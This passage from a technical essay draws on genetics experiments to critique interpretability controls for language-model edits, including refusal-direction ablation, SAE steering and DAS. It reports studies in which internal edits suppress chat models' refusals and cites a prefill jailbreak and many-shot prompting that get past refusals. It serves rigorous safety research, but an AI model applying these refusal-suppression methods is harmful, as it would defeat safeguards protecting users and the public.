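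The team also ran a null-background test on the drug. If OTS167 worked by inhibiting MELK, cells without MELK should have resisted it. But in one breast cancer line, halving growth took an average concentration of 11 nanomolar in cells with mutated MELK and 10 in the controls. A crystal structure shows that the drug binds to MELK, but it must stop cells from dividing in some other way. Showing that a reagent reaches its target therefore doesn't establish that its effect depends on that target.

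MELK was also an unusually misleading gene to study. *MELK expression correlates with tumor mitotic activity* reports that MELK levels follow how actively a tumor's cells are dividing. A reagent that stops division by acting on a different gene will therefore also lower MELK, and will look like a successful MELK knockdown. *MELK is not necessary for the proliferation of basal-like breast cancer cells* confirmed the main result using several other methods, including one that destroys the protein directly.

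The group's 2019 paper *Off-target toxicity is a common mechanism of action of cancer drugs* extended the approach to other drugs. It covered ten drugs aimed at six proteins, according to the review *What Are the Reasons for Continuing Failures in Cancer Therapy?*, and the drugs kept working in cells that lacked their supposed targets. The group found the real target of one of them, OTS964. Every cell line that became resistant to the drug had a mutation in a protein called CDK11, and introducing such a mutation into fresh cells made them resistant too.

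Cells die without CDK11, so researchers can't check a CDK11 inhibitor for off-target effects by testing it in cells that lack the protein. In *On-target toxicity limits the efficacy of CDK11 inhibition against cancers*, Julian, Crozier and colleagues (2025) instead gave cells a working version of CDK11 that the drug could not block. An effect of the drug is on-target if it disappears in those cells and off-target if it remains. In ordinary cells, the drug disrupted the processing of RNA from hundreds of genes. The resistant version restored normal processing, which showed that the disruption came from blocking CDK11.

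### When feature directions overlap

Model edits have off-target effects because feature directions overlap. A change along one direction also affects what later layers read along others.

Suppose an experimenter wants to suppress a feature with direction d, and a second feature has a unit direction e whose cosine with d is 0.3. On some input, the first feature is absent and the second has the value 5, so the relevant part of the stream is x = 5e. The readout along e is x·e = 5, but the readout along d is still 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. Directional ablation removes this 1.5, which lowers the readout along e to 5 − 1.5 × 0.3 = 4.55, a loss equal to the square of the cosine, or 9%.

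Steering has a much larger effect here because the size of the edit doesn't depend on what is in the stream. Adding 20d raises the readout along e by 20 × 0.3 = 6, from 5 to 11. Subtracting 20d lowers it to −1. If a behavior depends on the second feature, subtracting 20d may well stop it, and the experimenter will conclude that the first feature was responsible. Weaker overlaps matter too, since a push of 20 shifts the readout by 1 for every feature whose cosine with d is 0.05.

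In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) measured such side effects in six chat models. They steered the models toward or away from traits such as openness and sycophancy, which they hadn't chosen for any link to refusal. Depending on the trait, the share of harmful requests that the models answered rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. Under one type of jailbreak, the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation in this side effect in five models, but only 2% in the smallest model.

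When Li and colleagues removed the part of each steering vector that lay along the refusal direction, the side effect shrank by only about 15 to 25% in most of the models. So overlap with that direction predicts the side effect well but directly causes only part of it. The researchers suggest that refusal involves several directions, or that later layers rebuild the removed part. Either way, an experimenter can't rule out spillover just by making an edit perpendicular to one known direction.

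### Random features

A random feature is the obvious counterpart to a scrambled reagent. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included one in a search for features that would make two Qwen3 chat models refuse more often. The larger model refused 76% of one set of harmful requests without steering, 93% with the chosen feature strengthened, and 1.2% when steered with a random feature. On a second set, the figures were 68.5%, 95% and 2.3%.

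He and colleagues took this collapse as confirmation that the choice of feature is critical. That is fair when the goal is to increase refusal. But someone looking for a feature that *stops* refusal when steered could have drawn this one at random and concluded that they had found it. Even with the chosen feature, refusals of harmful requests rose, peaked and then fell to almost zero as the team increased the steering strength.

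A random control in *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had almost no effect. The model, a small one without chat training, gave harmful answers to 90.3% of disguised harmful requests before the random edit and 90.4% after it, and refusals fell from 3.7% to 3.3%. The two studies used different models, edits and strengths, so their results don't conflict, but they show that a control needs a fuller description than "we tried a random feature".

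The type of edit is one likely source of such differences. Few SAE features are active on any one token, so a random feature is usually at zero already and ablating it changes nothing, whereas steering applies its full change whether or not the feature is active. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) reports that in the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, ablating a set of refusal-related features changed the stream by 27.5% of its size, while ablating the same number of random features changed it by 2%. The random edit left the model's behavior nearly unchanged, but it was also about 14 times smaller.

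### Matching the strength and the place

In their main experiment, Luo and colleagues compared two ways of reducing refusal. The sparse edit ablated selected SAE features at one layer, and the dense edit steered along a refusal direction at every layer. Researchers have often argued that sparse edits are more precise because they change behavior more for the same amount of interference with the model. The team therefore compared edits that changed the residual stream by the same proportion, and counted the answers that were both harmful and coherent.

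On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the sparse edit looked more efficient until the team confined the dense edit to the same layer:

| Approximate change to the stream | Sparse minus dense, dense edit at all layers | Sparse minus dense, both at one layer |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | +9.4 points | −3.4 points |
| 20% | +10.4 points | −5.8 points |
| 30% | +6.6 points | −28.6 points |

The original comparison had matched the total size of the two edits but not their location. The dense edit was spread over the whole model, while the sparse edit was concentrated in a single layer. When both edits were made at that layer at the highest strength, the model gave coherent harmful answers to 20.9% of requests with the sparse edit and 49.6% with the dense edit. Restricting the dense edit to combinations of the selected features' directions lowered its rate only to 41.4%. The features were therefore not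 an especially efficient way to control refusal in this model.

In Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Gemma model, the sparse edit had a large advantage over the all-layer dense edit. Luo and colleagues did not repeat the same-layer comparison in these two models, so it is unknown whether the advantage would hold in that comparison.

### Broken text

An edit can also end a behavior by damaging the model's ability to write, as in the toy fluency circuit. He et al. scored an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot", so nonsense counted as a non-refusal. Their near-zero refusal rates with the random feature could reflect harmful answers, gibberish or both.

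Using a second model as the judge is of limited help because it can label incoherent outputs unsafe. After the strongest sparse edit that Luo and colleagues tried on the 9-billion-parameter model, only 31% of outputs were coherent. A human annotator read 30 of the incoherent outputs that the judge had labeled unsafe and found no meaningful harmful answer in any of them. Of 30 outputs from a milder edit that were both coherent and labeled unsafe, the annotator judged 25 to be harmful.

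An automatic coherence check did not solve the problem in the 2-billion-parameter model. After one sparse edit, 47.7% of answers passed the check and were rated unsafe by the first judge. The figure was only 0.8% with a second judge, which was trained to recognize whether an answer carries out the harmful request. The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems also fell by 44 to 50 percentage points more than under dense edits of similar size. An experimenter with only the first judge would have reported that the features control refusal, when the edit had mostly damaged the model.

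The choice of ability test also matters. When Luo and colleagues ablated random features in the 9-billion-parameter model, its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 69.2% to 68.1%, but its score on the mathematics problems fell from 70% to 38%. Multi-step reasoning seems to be more sensitive to damage than recognizing a correct answer, at least for this edit.

Ding and colleagues avoid some of this confusion by sorting answers into harmful answers, refusals, other safe answers and collapsed text, which no longer makes sense. One earlier method, which strengthens refusal features, reduced harmful answers from 90.3% to 65%, but refusals also fell, from 3.7% to 2.3%. Collapsed text rose from 0.3% to 19%, which accounts for nearly three quarters of the apparent improvement.

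### The replacement value

The measured effect of an ablation also depends on the value that replaces the original one. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can impair a model. Deletion removes the information that the original value carried about the input. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which may make later layers treat the input as a different one or may conflict with the rest of the stream in a way that never occurred during training. Only the effect of deletion reflects what the component contributed.

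To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson look for the constant that does the least damage. Let M(X) be the unedited model's output on an input X, M(X, a) its output with the component fixed at a, and L a measure of the difference between the two. Optimal ablation uses

a* = arg min_a E[L(M(X, a), M(X))],

where E is the average over the inputs for a task. A constant carries no information about which input the model received, so every constant deletes the same information. Any damage beyond the minimum must come from spoofing. The same holds for resampling from unrelated inputs, because the average damage from many constants can't be lower than the damage from the best one.

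For example, suppose a feature is 0 on half of the inputs and 4 on the other half, and the model's output is the square of the feature, so either 0 or 16. If L is the squared error, fixing the feature at a gives an average loss of

[(a² − 0)² + (a² − 16)²] / 2.

Zero ablation gives an average loss of (0 + 256)/2 = 128. Mean ablation sets a to 2 and gives (16 + 144)/2 = 80. Resampling gives 128, because 0 and 4 both produce that average loss. The best constant is √8, or about 2.83, which gives (64 + 64)/2 = 64. Half of the damage from zero ablation therefore came from choosing zero instead of the best constant.

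In a real model, the replacement can account for a much larger share of the measured effect. Li and Janson ablated individual attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a task that requires working out which of two people received an object. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation. Most of the loss under those three methods therefore came from the replacement.

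This gives a useful check on a suppression result. If refusals stop when a feature is set to zero but continue when it is set to a*, losing information can't have stopped them, because both edits remove the same information. As with mean ablation, however, the edit changes nothing if the feature has the same value on every input, even if every refusal depends on that feature. Also, a* may be a value the feature never takes on ordinary inputs, as the 2.83 in the example shows.

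### Controls for a suppression claim

Most of the genetic controls have a counterpart for model edits:

| Genetics | Language models | What the control can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Guides that cut dispensable DNA | Random features, with an equally large change to the stream at the same layers | Any edit of this size would stop the behavior |
| Several reagents for one gene | Directions found with different data or methods, and several replacement values | The result depends on an accident of one direction or value |
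| Guides for genes known to be essential | An edit known to damage the ability being tested | The test is too insensitive to detect damage |
| Separate measures of cell health | Separate scores for broken text and for reasoning | The behavior stopped because the model stopped working |
| A reagent applied to a null mutant | An edit applied where the feature is absent | The effect doesn't depend on the feature |

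One random feature is too few as a control. If the chosen feature were no different from random ones, it would still have a 1 in 2 chance of having a larger effect than a single random feature. With 19 random features, its chance of having the largest effect would be 1 in 20, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The random features should also go through the same selection as the chosen one. Arditi and colleagues chose their refusal direction partly for its effect on refusal, and He and colleagues picked the most effective of several SAE features. Choosing by effect is a reasonable way to find a good means of controlling a behavior, but it carries the same risk as the Mad2 screen, because it favors candidates whose side effects contribute to the result. The best of 100 candidates should be compared with the best of 100 random directions, using new prompts after the selection.

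To confirm that the edit lowered the feature, experimenters should measure the feature before the model starts to write. Once one run produces a refusal and the other an answer, a refusal-related feature may be lower in the second run simply because the text is different. The same problem arises with low MELK levels in cells that had stopped dividing for another reason.

### A null-background test for models

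Interpretability has no established version of the null-background test, so this design is a proposal. Suppose a researcher claims that a feature representing harm produces refusals, and that steering against it stops them. Chat models also decline requests for other reasons, such as being unable to make a phone call. The researcher would collect requests of this kind, confirm with a separate measure that the harm feature is inactive on them, and apply the same edit. If refusals of harmful requests fell from 95% to 10% and these other refusals fell only from 95% to 90%, the effect would depend largely on the feature being present. If the other refusals fell to 15%, the edit would be able to stop refusals without removing any representation of harm.

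The edit has to be the same size in both groups. Clamping an inactive SAE feature to zero changes nothing, so that edit would pass the test even if it affected overlapping features when the feature was active. The researcher should instead subtract the amount that clamping removes when the feature is active. If the feature is usually 3 on harmful requests, the matched edit subtracts 3d from the residual stream on the other requests. Directional ablation needs the same adjustment because it removes only the component already present along d.

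A failed test would show that removing the feature was not needed to produce the effect, but it would not identify the cause. Subtracting 3d where the feature is absent leaves a negative value along d, and later layers might react to that value rather than to a change in some other feature.

Some existing checks come close to this design. The selection procedure of Arditi and colleagues, which He and colleagues reused, rejects directions whose ablation changes the model's predictions too much on harmless requests. Ding and colleagues measured unintended changes outside the harmful requests their method targets, and their strongest edit scored 26.4% on this measure. But a harmless request may still contain a low level of the feature, and neither check shows whether the edit can stop refusals that don't involve the feature.

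If the model never refuses without the feature, then no suitable requests exist, and the researcher is in the same position as with CDK11. The counterpart of the drug-resistant protein would be to keep the edit but supply the original value along d to the later components that supposedly use the feature, while all other components still receive the edited stream. If refusals returned, the edit had stopped them by changing what those components received; otherwise, it had also acted by another route. The researcher would first have to identify the components that use the feature, because restoring the value for every component would undo the edit.

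## Does the model use the feature at the values it normally takes?

An edit that changes only the intended feature can still mislead if it sets that feature to a value the model never produces on its own. Directional ablation sets the activation along a refusal direction to zero, even if no ordinary harmless request brings it that low, and negative steering can push it lower still. Refusals may then stop because the model is in a state that ordinary text never produces.

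Geneticists face this problem when they overexpress a gene, making cells produce more of its product than usual or produce it in the wrong place. In 1995, Walter Gehring's group in Basel switched on the fruit fly gene *eyeless* in tissue that would have become legs, wings and antennae, and eyes grew there. This was strong evidence that the gene can trigger eye development, but not that it does anything in an ordinary leg, where it is inactive. Excess product can also have effects that don't occur in a normal animal, for instance by binding to molecules that it hardly binds at normal levels.

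### A feature for unfamiliar names

In 2025, Ferrando and colleagues reported two SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, that respond to whether the model can recall facts about the person or thing in a question. They used the names of basketball players, movies, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One feature is more active on unknown names. Steering with it made the model decline to answer, which suggests that the model uses this feature to avoid guessing about unknown names.

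Che and Li first reproduced this evidence. In pairs of known and unknown names of the same kind, the feature had a higher value on the unknown name about 75% of the time. They then steered as Ferrando and colleagues had, adding 400 times the feature's direction at every token from the last token of the name to the end of the prompt. The added vector was roughly twice as long as the stream vector. On 400 questions about unknown names, abstention rose from 33% to 79%. Abstention includes any reply without a real answer, such as an admission of uncertainty or a claim that the movie doesn't exist.

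One experiment used 400 new questions and set the feature to a chosen value only at the last token of the name. The feature's unedited values at that token had a median of 4.8 and a maximum of 31.7. Setting it to 15.5, near the 95th percentile of its natural values, raised abstention from 37% to 38.5%, a change of 1.5 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting it to 117.8, the value that the published steering produces, raised abstention by 12 points, to 49%. So the feature does control abstention, but at this token the effect is clear only far outside the feature's natural range.

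The number of edited tokens also made a large difference. The same extreme value raised abstention by 12 points when applied at one token and by 46 points when the steering continued to the end of the prompt. Che and Li did not test natural values across all those tokens, so a natural increase across them might raise abstention by more than the 1.5 points they found.

The other published feature, which is more active on known names, failed a test that required no extreme values. The test used 500 pairs of questions, one with a familiar name, such as *Battlefield Play4Free*, and the other with a rare name for the same thing, such as BFP4F. Accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the familiar name. Copying the entire residual stream at the name's last token from the familiar version to the rare one recovered 10.6 of those points. Copying only the feature's value changed accuracy by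 −0.2 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 1.6. The information that helped the model was present at that token, but hardly any of it was in the feature.

### Moving natural values between inputs

The copying experiment is one of a family of tests that Che and Li use to measure sufficiency and use. Each test starts from a pair of matched inputs. The target input c₁ tends to produce the behavior and the comparison input c₀ does not, or does so less often. For abstention, c₁ is a question about an unknown name and c₀ is a question of the same type about a known one. Let Z₁ and Z₀ be the feature's natural values on these inputs, and let Y(c, z) be the behavior on input c when the experimenter sets the feature to z. The natural contrast is the average difference between the two unedited inputs:

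Δ = E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)].

Installation copies the target's value into the comparison input, and removal copies the comparison's value into the target. Che and Li report both as fractions of the natural contrast:

installation = E[Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

removal = E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ.

An installation score of 1 means that the feature's natural value is enough to reproduce the whole difference in behavior, so the score measures sufficiency. Removal is a form of suppression that lowers the feature to a value it has on a real input instead of to zero or below.

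The third test, downstream rescue, takes its name from genetics. After knocking out a gene, geneticists often put a normal copy back, ideally with its own control sequences so that cells make the normal amount of its product in the normal places. If the trait returns, the missing gene was responsible for the loss. The amount matters because an excess can rescue a mutant for the wrong reason. In yeast, many extra copies of some other genes can restore a mutant's growth, even though the mutant already has working copies of those genes.

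In Che and Li's version, the experimenter edits the model at an early layer so that both the feature and the behavior change, then restores the feature to its natural value at a later layer while the early edit stays in place. If Y_U is the behavior under the early edit and Y_UR is the behavior after the restoration, then

rescue = E[Y_UR − Y_U] / E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y_U].

This is the share of the lost behavior that comes back. A close parallel in genetics is a mold that can no longer make an amino acid. Its growth returns if it is given a chemical from after the blocked step in the pathway, but not one from before it.

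Che and Li applied these tests to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They used 400 pairs of questions and computed the direction by subtracting the average stream on known names from the average on unknown names, the same method that produced the refusal direction. The model abstained on 30% of questions about known names and 74.75% of questions about unknown names, a natural contrast of 44.75 points. Installation raised abstention on known names from 30% to 70%, which is 40 points, or 0.89 of the contrast. Removal lowered abstention on unknown names from 74.75% to 71.75%, which is only 3 points, or 0.07 of the contrast. In the rescue test, the early edit lowered abstention on unknown names by 12.5 points, to 62.25%, and restoring the direction recovered 3.25 of those points, or 0.26 of the drop.

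This direction would have looked like the model's own signal for an unknown name to a researcher who only installed it, and almost irrelevant to one who only removed it.

### Sufficiency without use, and use without sufficiency

Che and Li tested the same kind of direction in Gemma 2 2B, along with the two published features and a set of grammar features described below:

| What they edited | Natural contrast | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
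|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar features, decoder update | 7.32 units | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Grammar features, encoder-constrained update | 7.32 units | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Llama direction for unknown names | 44.75 points | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Gemma direction for unknown names | 27.7 points | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Gemma unknown-name feature | 27.7 points | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Gemma known-name feature | 27.7 points | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |

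Gemma's direction shows the opposite pattern to Llama's. Removing it eliminated 0.61 of the contrast, but installing it produced only 0.27. Both this gap and the low rescue score would make sense if abstention in Gemma required several signals together.

In Llama, the high installation score and low removal score suggest that several signals can each trigger abstention. But if so, restoring one of them should have brought back most of the lost behavior, and it brought back only about a quarter. The early edit may have reduced abstention by routes that the later direction can't override. Self-repair, in which later components make up for an edit, could also have made the model seem to use the direction less than it does. Che and Li therefore measure use by the larger of the removal and rescue scores, and they treat a low score as weak evidence rather than proof that the model ignores the direction.

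The confidence intervals for the two published features all include zero, but with 148 pairs they are wide. The interval for installing the unknown-name feature runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so the feature could still account for up to about a third of the contrast. The stronger claim, that the model decides whether to answer based on this one feature, is harder to defend. On the same pairs, removing the Gemma direction had a much larger effect than removing either feature. Gemma therefore does seem to depend on some representation of familiarity at this token, but neither SAE feature captures much of it.

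The model does use the grammar features at the values they normally take. In English, "the nurse" takes "is" and "the nurses" takes "are". Marks and colleagues had identified SAE features that take part in this choice in the small Pythia-70M model. Che and Li tested 147 of these features, spread over six layers, as one set, on nouns that had not been used to choose them. They measured the model's score for the singular verb minus its score for the plural verb. This difference averaged −3.2 after plural subjects and 4.1 after singular ones. Setting the features to their singular values after a plural subject raised it to 3.7, and setting them to their plural values after a singular subject lowered it to −2.9. Random sets of the same size, matched for how often their features are active, moved it by only 0.28 to 0.65, although the real set changed the stream only about twice as much as they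 did.

The grammar set nearly meets both standards at natural values, so the tests are not so strict that every feature must fail. But the comparison with the published name features is uneven, because it compares 147 features at six layers with one feature at one layer. A fairer comparison would use a similarly broad set of features for familiar and unfamiliar names.

### Two ways to write the same value

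The table lists the grammar features twice because "give the feature its natural value" does not fully specify an edit. The decoder update adds the required change along each feature's direction:

x' = x + Σ (a_i* − a_i) d_i,

where a_i is the current activity of feature i and a_i* is the requested one. Since feature directions overlap, running the SAE's encoder on x' does not return exactly the requested values. The encoder-constrained update instead searches for a change to the stream after which the encoder does return them, to within 0.001.

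The second method is far more accurate as measured by the encoder, but it reproduced the behavior less well. Installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56. The model's later layers take the residual stream as input, not the output of an encoder trained afterwards, and the two methods change the stream differently. Counting only which verb the model preferred would not have revealed this difference in performance, because the two methods gave the right verb on 229 and 230 of the 232 pairs.

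A similar gap affects the unknown-name feature. Adding one unit of its direction raises the feature's activity, as measured by the encoder, by only about 0.28, so the experimenter has to add about 3.5 units to raise the activity by one. The feature then has a value it normally takes, but the stream as a whole may be in a state that doesn't normally occur.

### One token or the whole model

Che and Li also fitted a refusal direction in Gemma, using prompts that differed only in whether the instruction was to answer or to refuse. Setting the direction at one layer and one token to its average value on the refusal prompts raised refusals by 29 points. Natural values at a single token can therefore be large enough to matter, despite the weak results for the published features.

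Suppressing refusal at the same place had a much smaller effect. Setting the direction to its average on the "answer" prompts lowered refusals by 6 points, and setting it to zero lowered them by 5. Ablating the same direction at every layer and token position lowered refusals by 45 points on the same 100 prompts.

Setting the direction to zero or to its natural average gave nearly the same result at the single token, so that choice can't explain the gap between 5 points and 45. The number of places edited is the more likely explanation. The model may carry the refusal signal at many tokens and layers, so that the wider ablation removes copies that the narrow one leaves. Or many edits that are harmless individually may together produce a state far from any the model normally reaches. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter could set the direction to its "answer" average at every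 layer and position. If refusals again fell by about 45 points, the large effect would not be due to the use of zero.

### Dormant pathways

Even a natural value along one direction can produce an unnatural state, because the rest of the state still comes from another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network of three hidden units. It takes a number x, computes the hidden state (x, 0, x), and outputs

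y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is called "dormant" because it is always zero. Only the third carries x from input to output.

Suppose the network runs on x = 1, and the experimenter copies in a value from a run on x = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two units. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output the network normally gives for x = 5, but the edit did not change the third unit, which normally carries the input to the output. Instead, it took the difference between the two runs in the disconnected first unit and added half of it to the dormant second unit. The copied value came from a normal run, but the second unit never equals 2 in normal operation.

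Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. Each test sentence mentions two people, such as Mary and John, and stops just before naming the person John gave something to, so the model should continue with "Mary". They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that copying its value from one prompt to another changes the answer in the intended way. In an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, copying along the trained direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers, the reduction was only 13.5%. When they copied the layer's entire activity, the preference increased by 8%.

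By contrast, copying along a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, so on average the model preferred the wrong name. The reduction was 127.5% without the mostly ignored part, and 123.6% when the whole stream was copied at that token. The team recommends working in the residual stream, where Che and Li made their edits, because every update at a token passes through it and no earlier signal can bypass the edit.

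Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). Their main objection is that the test of dropping the ignored part also rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, the third unit is obviously the right answer, but its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part that the output ignores, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying along the remainder alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the third unit would also count as an illusion under this test. They argue that natural activity usually varies partly along directions that later layers ignore, and they see nothing suspicious in that.

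The figure of 1.8 depends on using the remainder at its reduced length. If the experimenter rescales it to length 1, as the usual copying formula requires, the hidden state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the third unit passes. But the remainder of the misleading direction points along the same line, so it passes too. Either way, the test fails to separate the good direction from the misleading one in this network. Makelov and colleagues also concede that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden units would put the misleading direction in the third unit's place.

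Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because copying along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. But the model's preference can shift substantially without changing its answer. The model typically favored the right name by about 33 to 1, and reducing the log odds by 46.7% would leave odds of roughly 6 to 1.

These objections don't affect the comparison with the layer's entire activity, because it doesn't depend on splitting the direction into parts or on what counts as an illusion. Giving the whole layer the values it has for the other sentence does not move the answer toward the other name, so the layer as a whole doesn't normally have the effect that the trained direction has. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the layer could instead contain two real signals that cancel each other. They consider this unlikely, partly because they could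 find such directions even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported cases as interesting evidence of "latent causal structure". The experiment is compatible with that if the phrase means something the network can be made to do, but it gives no reason to believe that the model uses the direction.

### When part of a state does more than the whole

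Copying the MLP direction had a larger effect than copying everything in the layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that a larger effect doesn't imply that the method isolated the concept from the surrounding noise.

Let Δ be the difference between the states on two inputs, and let w be the sensitivity of the output, meaning how much it changes per unit of movement in each coordinate. For small changes, copying the whole state changes the output by w·Δ. Copying only along a unit direction d changes it by (w·d)(d·Δ), because the edit moves the state by d·Δ along d and the output responds to that movement in proportion to w·d. If d₁, d₂ and so on are perpendicular directions that together span the space, their effects add up to the effect of the whole:

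Σ (w·d_i)(d_i·Δ) = w·Δ.

One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the other parts add up to a negative number, which means that together they move the output in the opposite direction.

For example, suppose that replacing a harmful request with a harmless one moves the state by Δ = (1, 0), and that refusal falls by 1 for each unit of movement along either coordinate, so w = (1, 1). Copying the whole state lowers refusal by 1, and so does copying only along (1, 0), the direction in which the requests differ. Copying along (0.924, 0.383), halfway between Δ and w, lowers refusal by 1.207, even though this direction is a poorer guide to how the requests differ. The effect is larger because the edit moves the state by (0.854, 0.354), which includes movement along the second coordinate, where the requests don't differ. Copying along the perpendicular direction raises refusal by 0.207, so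 the two edits together lower it by 1.

The best single direction always lies halfway between Δ and w. If the angle between them is θ, its effect divided by that of the whole state is

(1 + 1/cos θ) / 2.

This gives 1.207 at 45 degrees, as in the example, and about 3.4 at 80 degrees. At 90 degrees, the whole state has no effect but the best direction still does, which is the pattern produced by combining a disconnected direction with a dormant one.

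Training a direction to have a large effect therefore tends to select this kind of mixture. Tanyel and Ayvaz ran DAS on 90 tasks in 14 models, at the last state before the output. Replacing that whole state has the same effect as replacing the whole input, because the output depends only on that state. Yet with the usual training objective, the learned direction had a larger effect than replacing the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. When they changed only the objective, so that training aimed to match the whole-state effect, the result was typically within about 3% of it, which shows that most of the excess had come from the objective.

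An effect larger than the whole state's isn't evidence against a direction either. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated also had a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% versus 123.6%). In the three-unit network, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so comparing effect sizes would not reveal that it is misleading. The comparison measures how large an effect natural activity at that location would have produced, but not whether the direction represents the right concept.

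The proof is an approximation for small changes, and the experiments test copying rather than ablation or steering. A difference between averages, like the refusal direction, is also less exposed to this problem because it wasn't trained to have a larger effect. Still, Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that the problem poses a risk for safety work, because an edit trained to remove a behavior may work through a route the network doesn't normally use and leave the usual route in place. Before relying on such an edit, a researcher could copy in the whole state at the same place from a matched input without the behavior. If the trained edit stops the behavior but the whole-state copy does not, the edit's success is poor evidence that the model produces the behavior there.

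### States that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering almost certainly puts a model into an internal state that no prompt would produce.

A model has a fixed vocabulary and a limited context, so there are only finitely many prompts. The states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and a steered state matches one of them only if the steering vector leads exactly from one point to another. For any two prompts, the squared distance between the steered state of one and the natural state of the other is a very smooth function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance isn't zero. The result covers steering vectors computed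 as differences between averages. Even a vector designed to match another prompt's state at one token would almost certainly fail to match it at the next.

The theorem alone is little evidence about whether steering misleads. It would also hold for a vector a billion times weaker, which would have no noticeable effect on the model. How much an edit matters depends on its size and how later layers respond, but the proof covers only exact matches.

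Mishra and colleagues found some evidence, in three small chat models, that steered states lie far from the states that prompts produce. They searched the vocabulary for the token that would produce each state. For states from ordinary runs, this recovered the original prompts. For steered states, the search failed at the first token every time because no token produced a state close enough to match. When they chose the nearest token at each position instead, they mostly recovered the original prompt, on which the models behaved normally, rather than a different prompt that would produce the steered behavior. The search considered only prompts of the same length.

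They also compared steering with a jailbreak that puts many examples of harmful answers before the request. With 32 or 64 examples, a small Llama model often stopped refusing. But as the number of examples grew, its internal states moved further from those produced by steering. The two methods ended refusal through different internal changes, so explaining one would not explain the other.

Forcing a reply to begin with "Here" got past Llama 3 8B's refusals on 93% of harmful requests, compared with 99% for steering against the refusal direction. In a version of the model trained to withstand disturbances to its internal activity, the forced word never worked, while steering still succeeded on 91%. These rates come from searching for stock phrases, so they may count incoherent replies as successes. Even so, the second model's results show that suppressing refusal from inside doesn't imply that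 a user could do it with this kind of prompt.

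## Can other parts of the model do the feature's work?

Removing a component that does a lot in the unedited model may have little effect, because other components can sometimes do the same job. Removing Llama's direction for unknown names barely reduced abstention, so Che and Li had to allow for this possibility. Redundancy also matters when suppression succeeds, because the drop in the behavior is the net effect of the edit and the rest of the model's response to it.

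### Duplicate genes

In 2002, Guri Giaever and colleagues described a collection of baker's yeast strains that each lacked one gene. The collection covered nearly all of yeast's roughly 6,000 genes. Only about 19% of these genes were essential for growth in a nutrient-rich medium, and most strains lacking one of the other genes grew about as well as ordinary yeast.

Many of the genes that seemed dispensable are important under other conditions. For instance, a gene for making an amino acid is of little use to a cell that can absorb the amino acid from its surroundings. In 2008, Maureen Hillenmeyer and colleagues ran more than 1,000 growth tests on the deletion strains with various drugs and stresses, and 97% of the deletions had a measurable effect in at least one test.

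In other cases, a second gene does the same job. Yeast has two genes, *HMG1* and *HMG2*, for an enzyme it needs to make part of its cell membranes. It can survive losing either gene but not both, a pattern geneticists call synthetic lethality. Such pairs often arise when a cell accidentally copies a stretch of DNA. In 2003, Zhenglong Gu and colleagues estimated that duplicate genes explain at least a quarter of the yeast gene deletions that have no visible effect.

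Redundancy can also be partial, so geneticists compare a double mutant's growth with what they would expect if the two genes were unrelated. If one deletion reduces growth to 90% of normal and another reduces it to 80%, they expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% for the double mutant. Growth below 72% suggests that each gene had been partly compensating for the loss of the other. Michael Costanzo and colleagues reported in 2016 that they had made more than 23 million yeast double mutants. For about 550,000 pairs of genes, the double mutant grew worse than expected, and for about 350,000 it grew better.

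### Passive redundancy and backup

For a language model, the usual expectation is a sum rather than a product, because components add their outputs to the residual stream. Let L(A) and L(B) be the losses from removing components A and B separately, and L(A, B) the loss from removing both. The interaction is

I = L(A, B) − L(A) − L(B).

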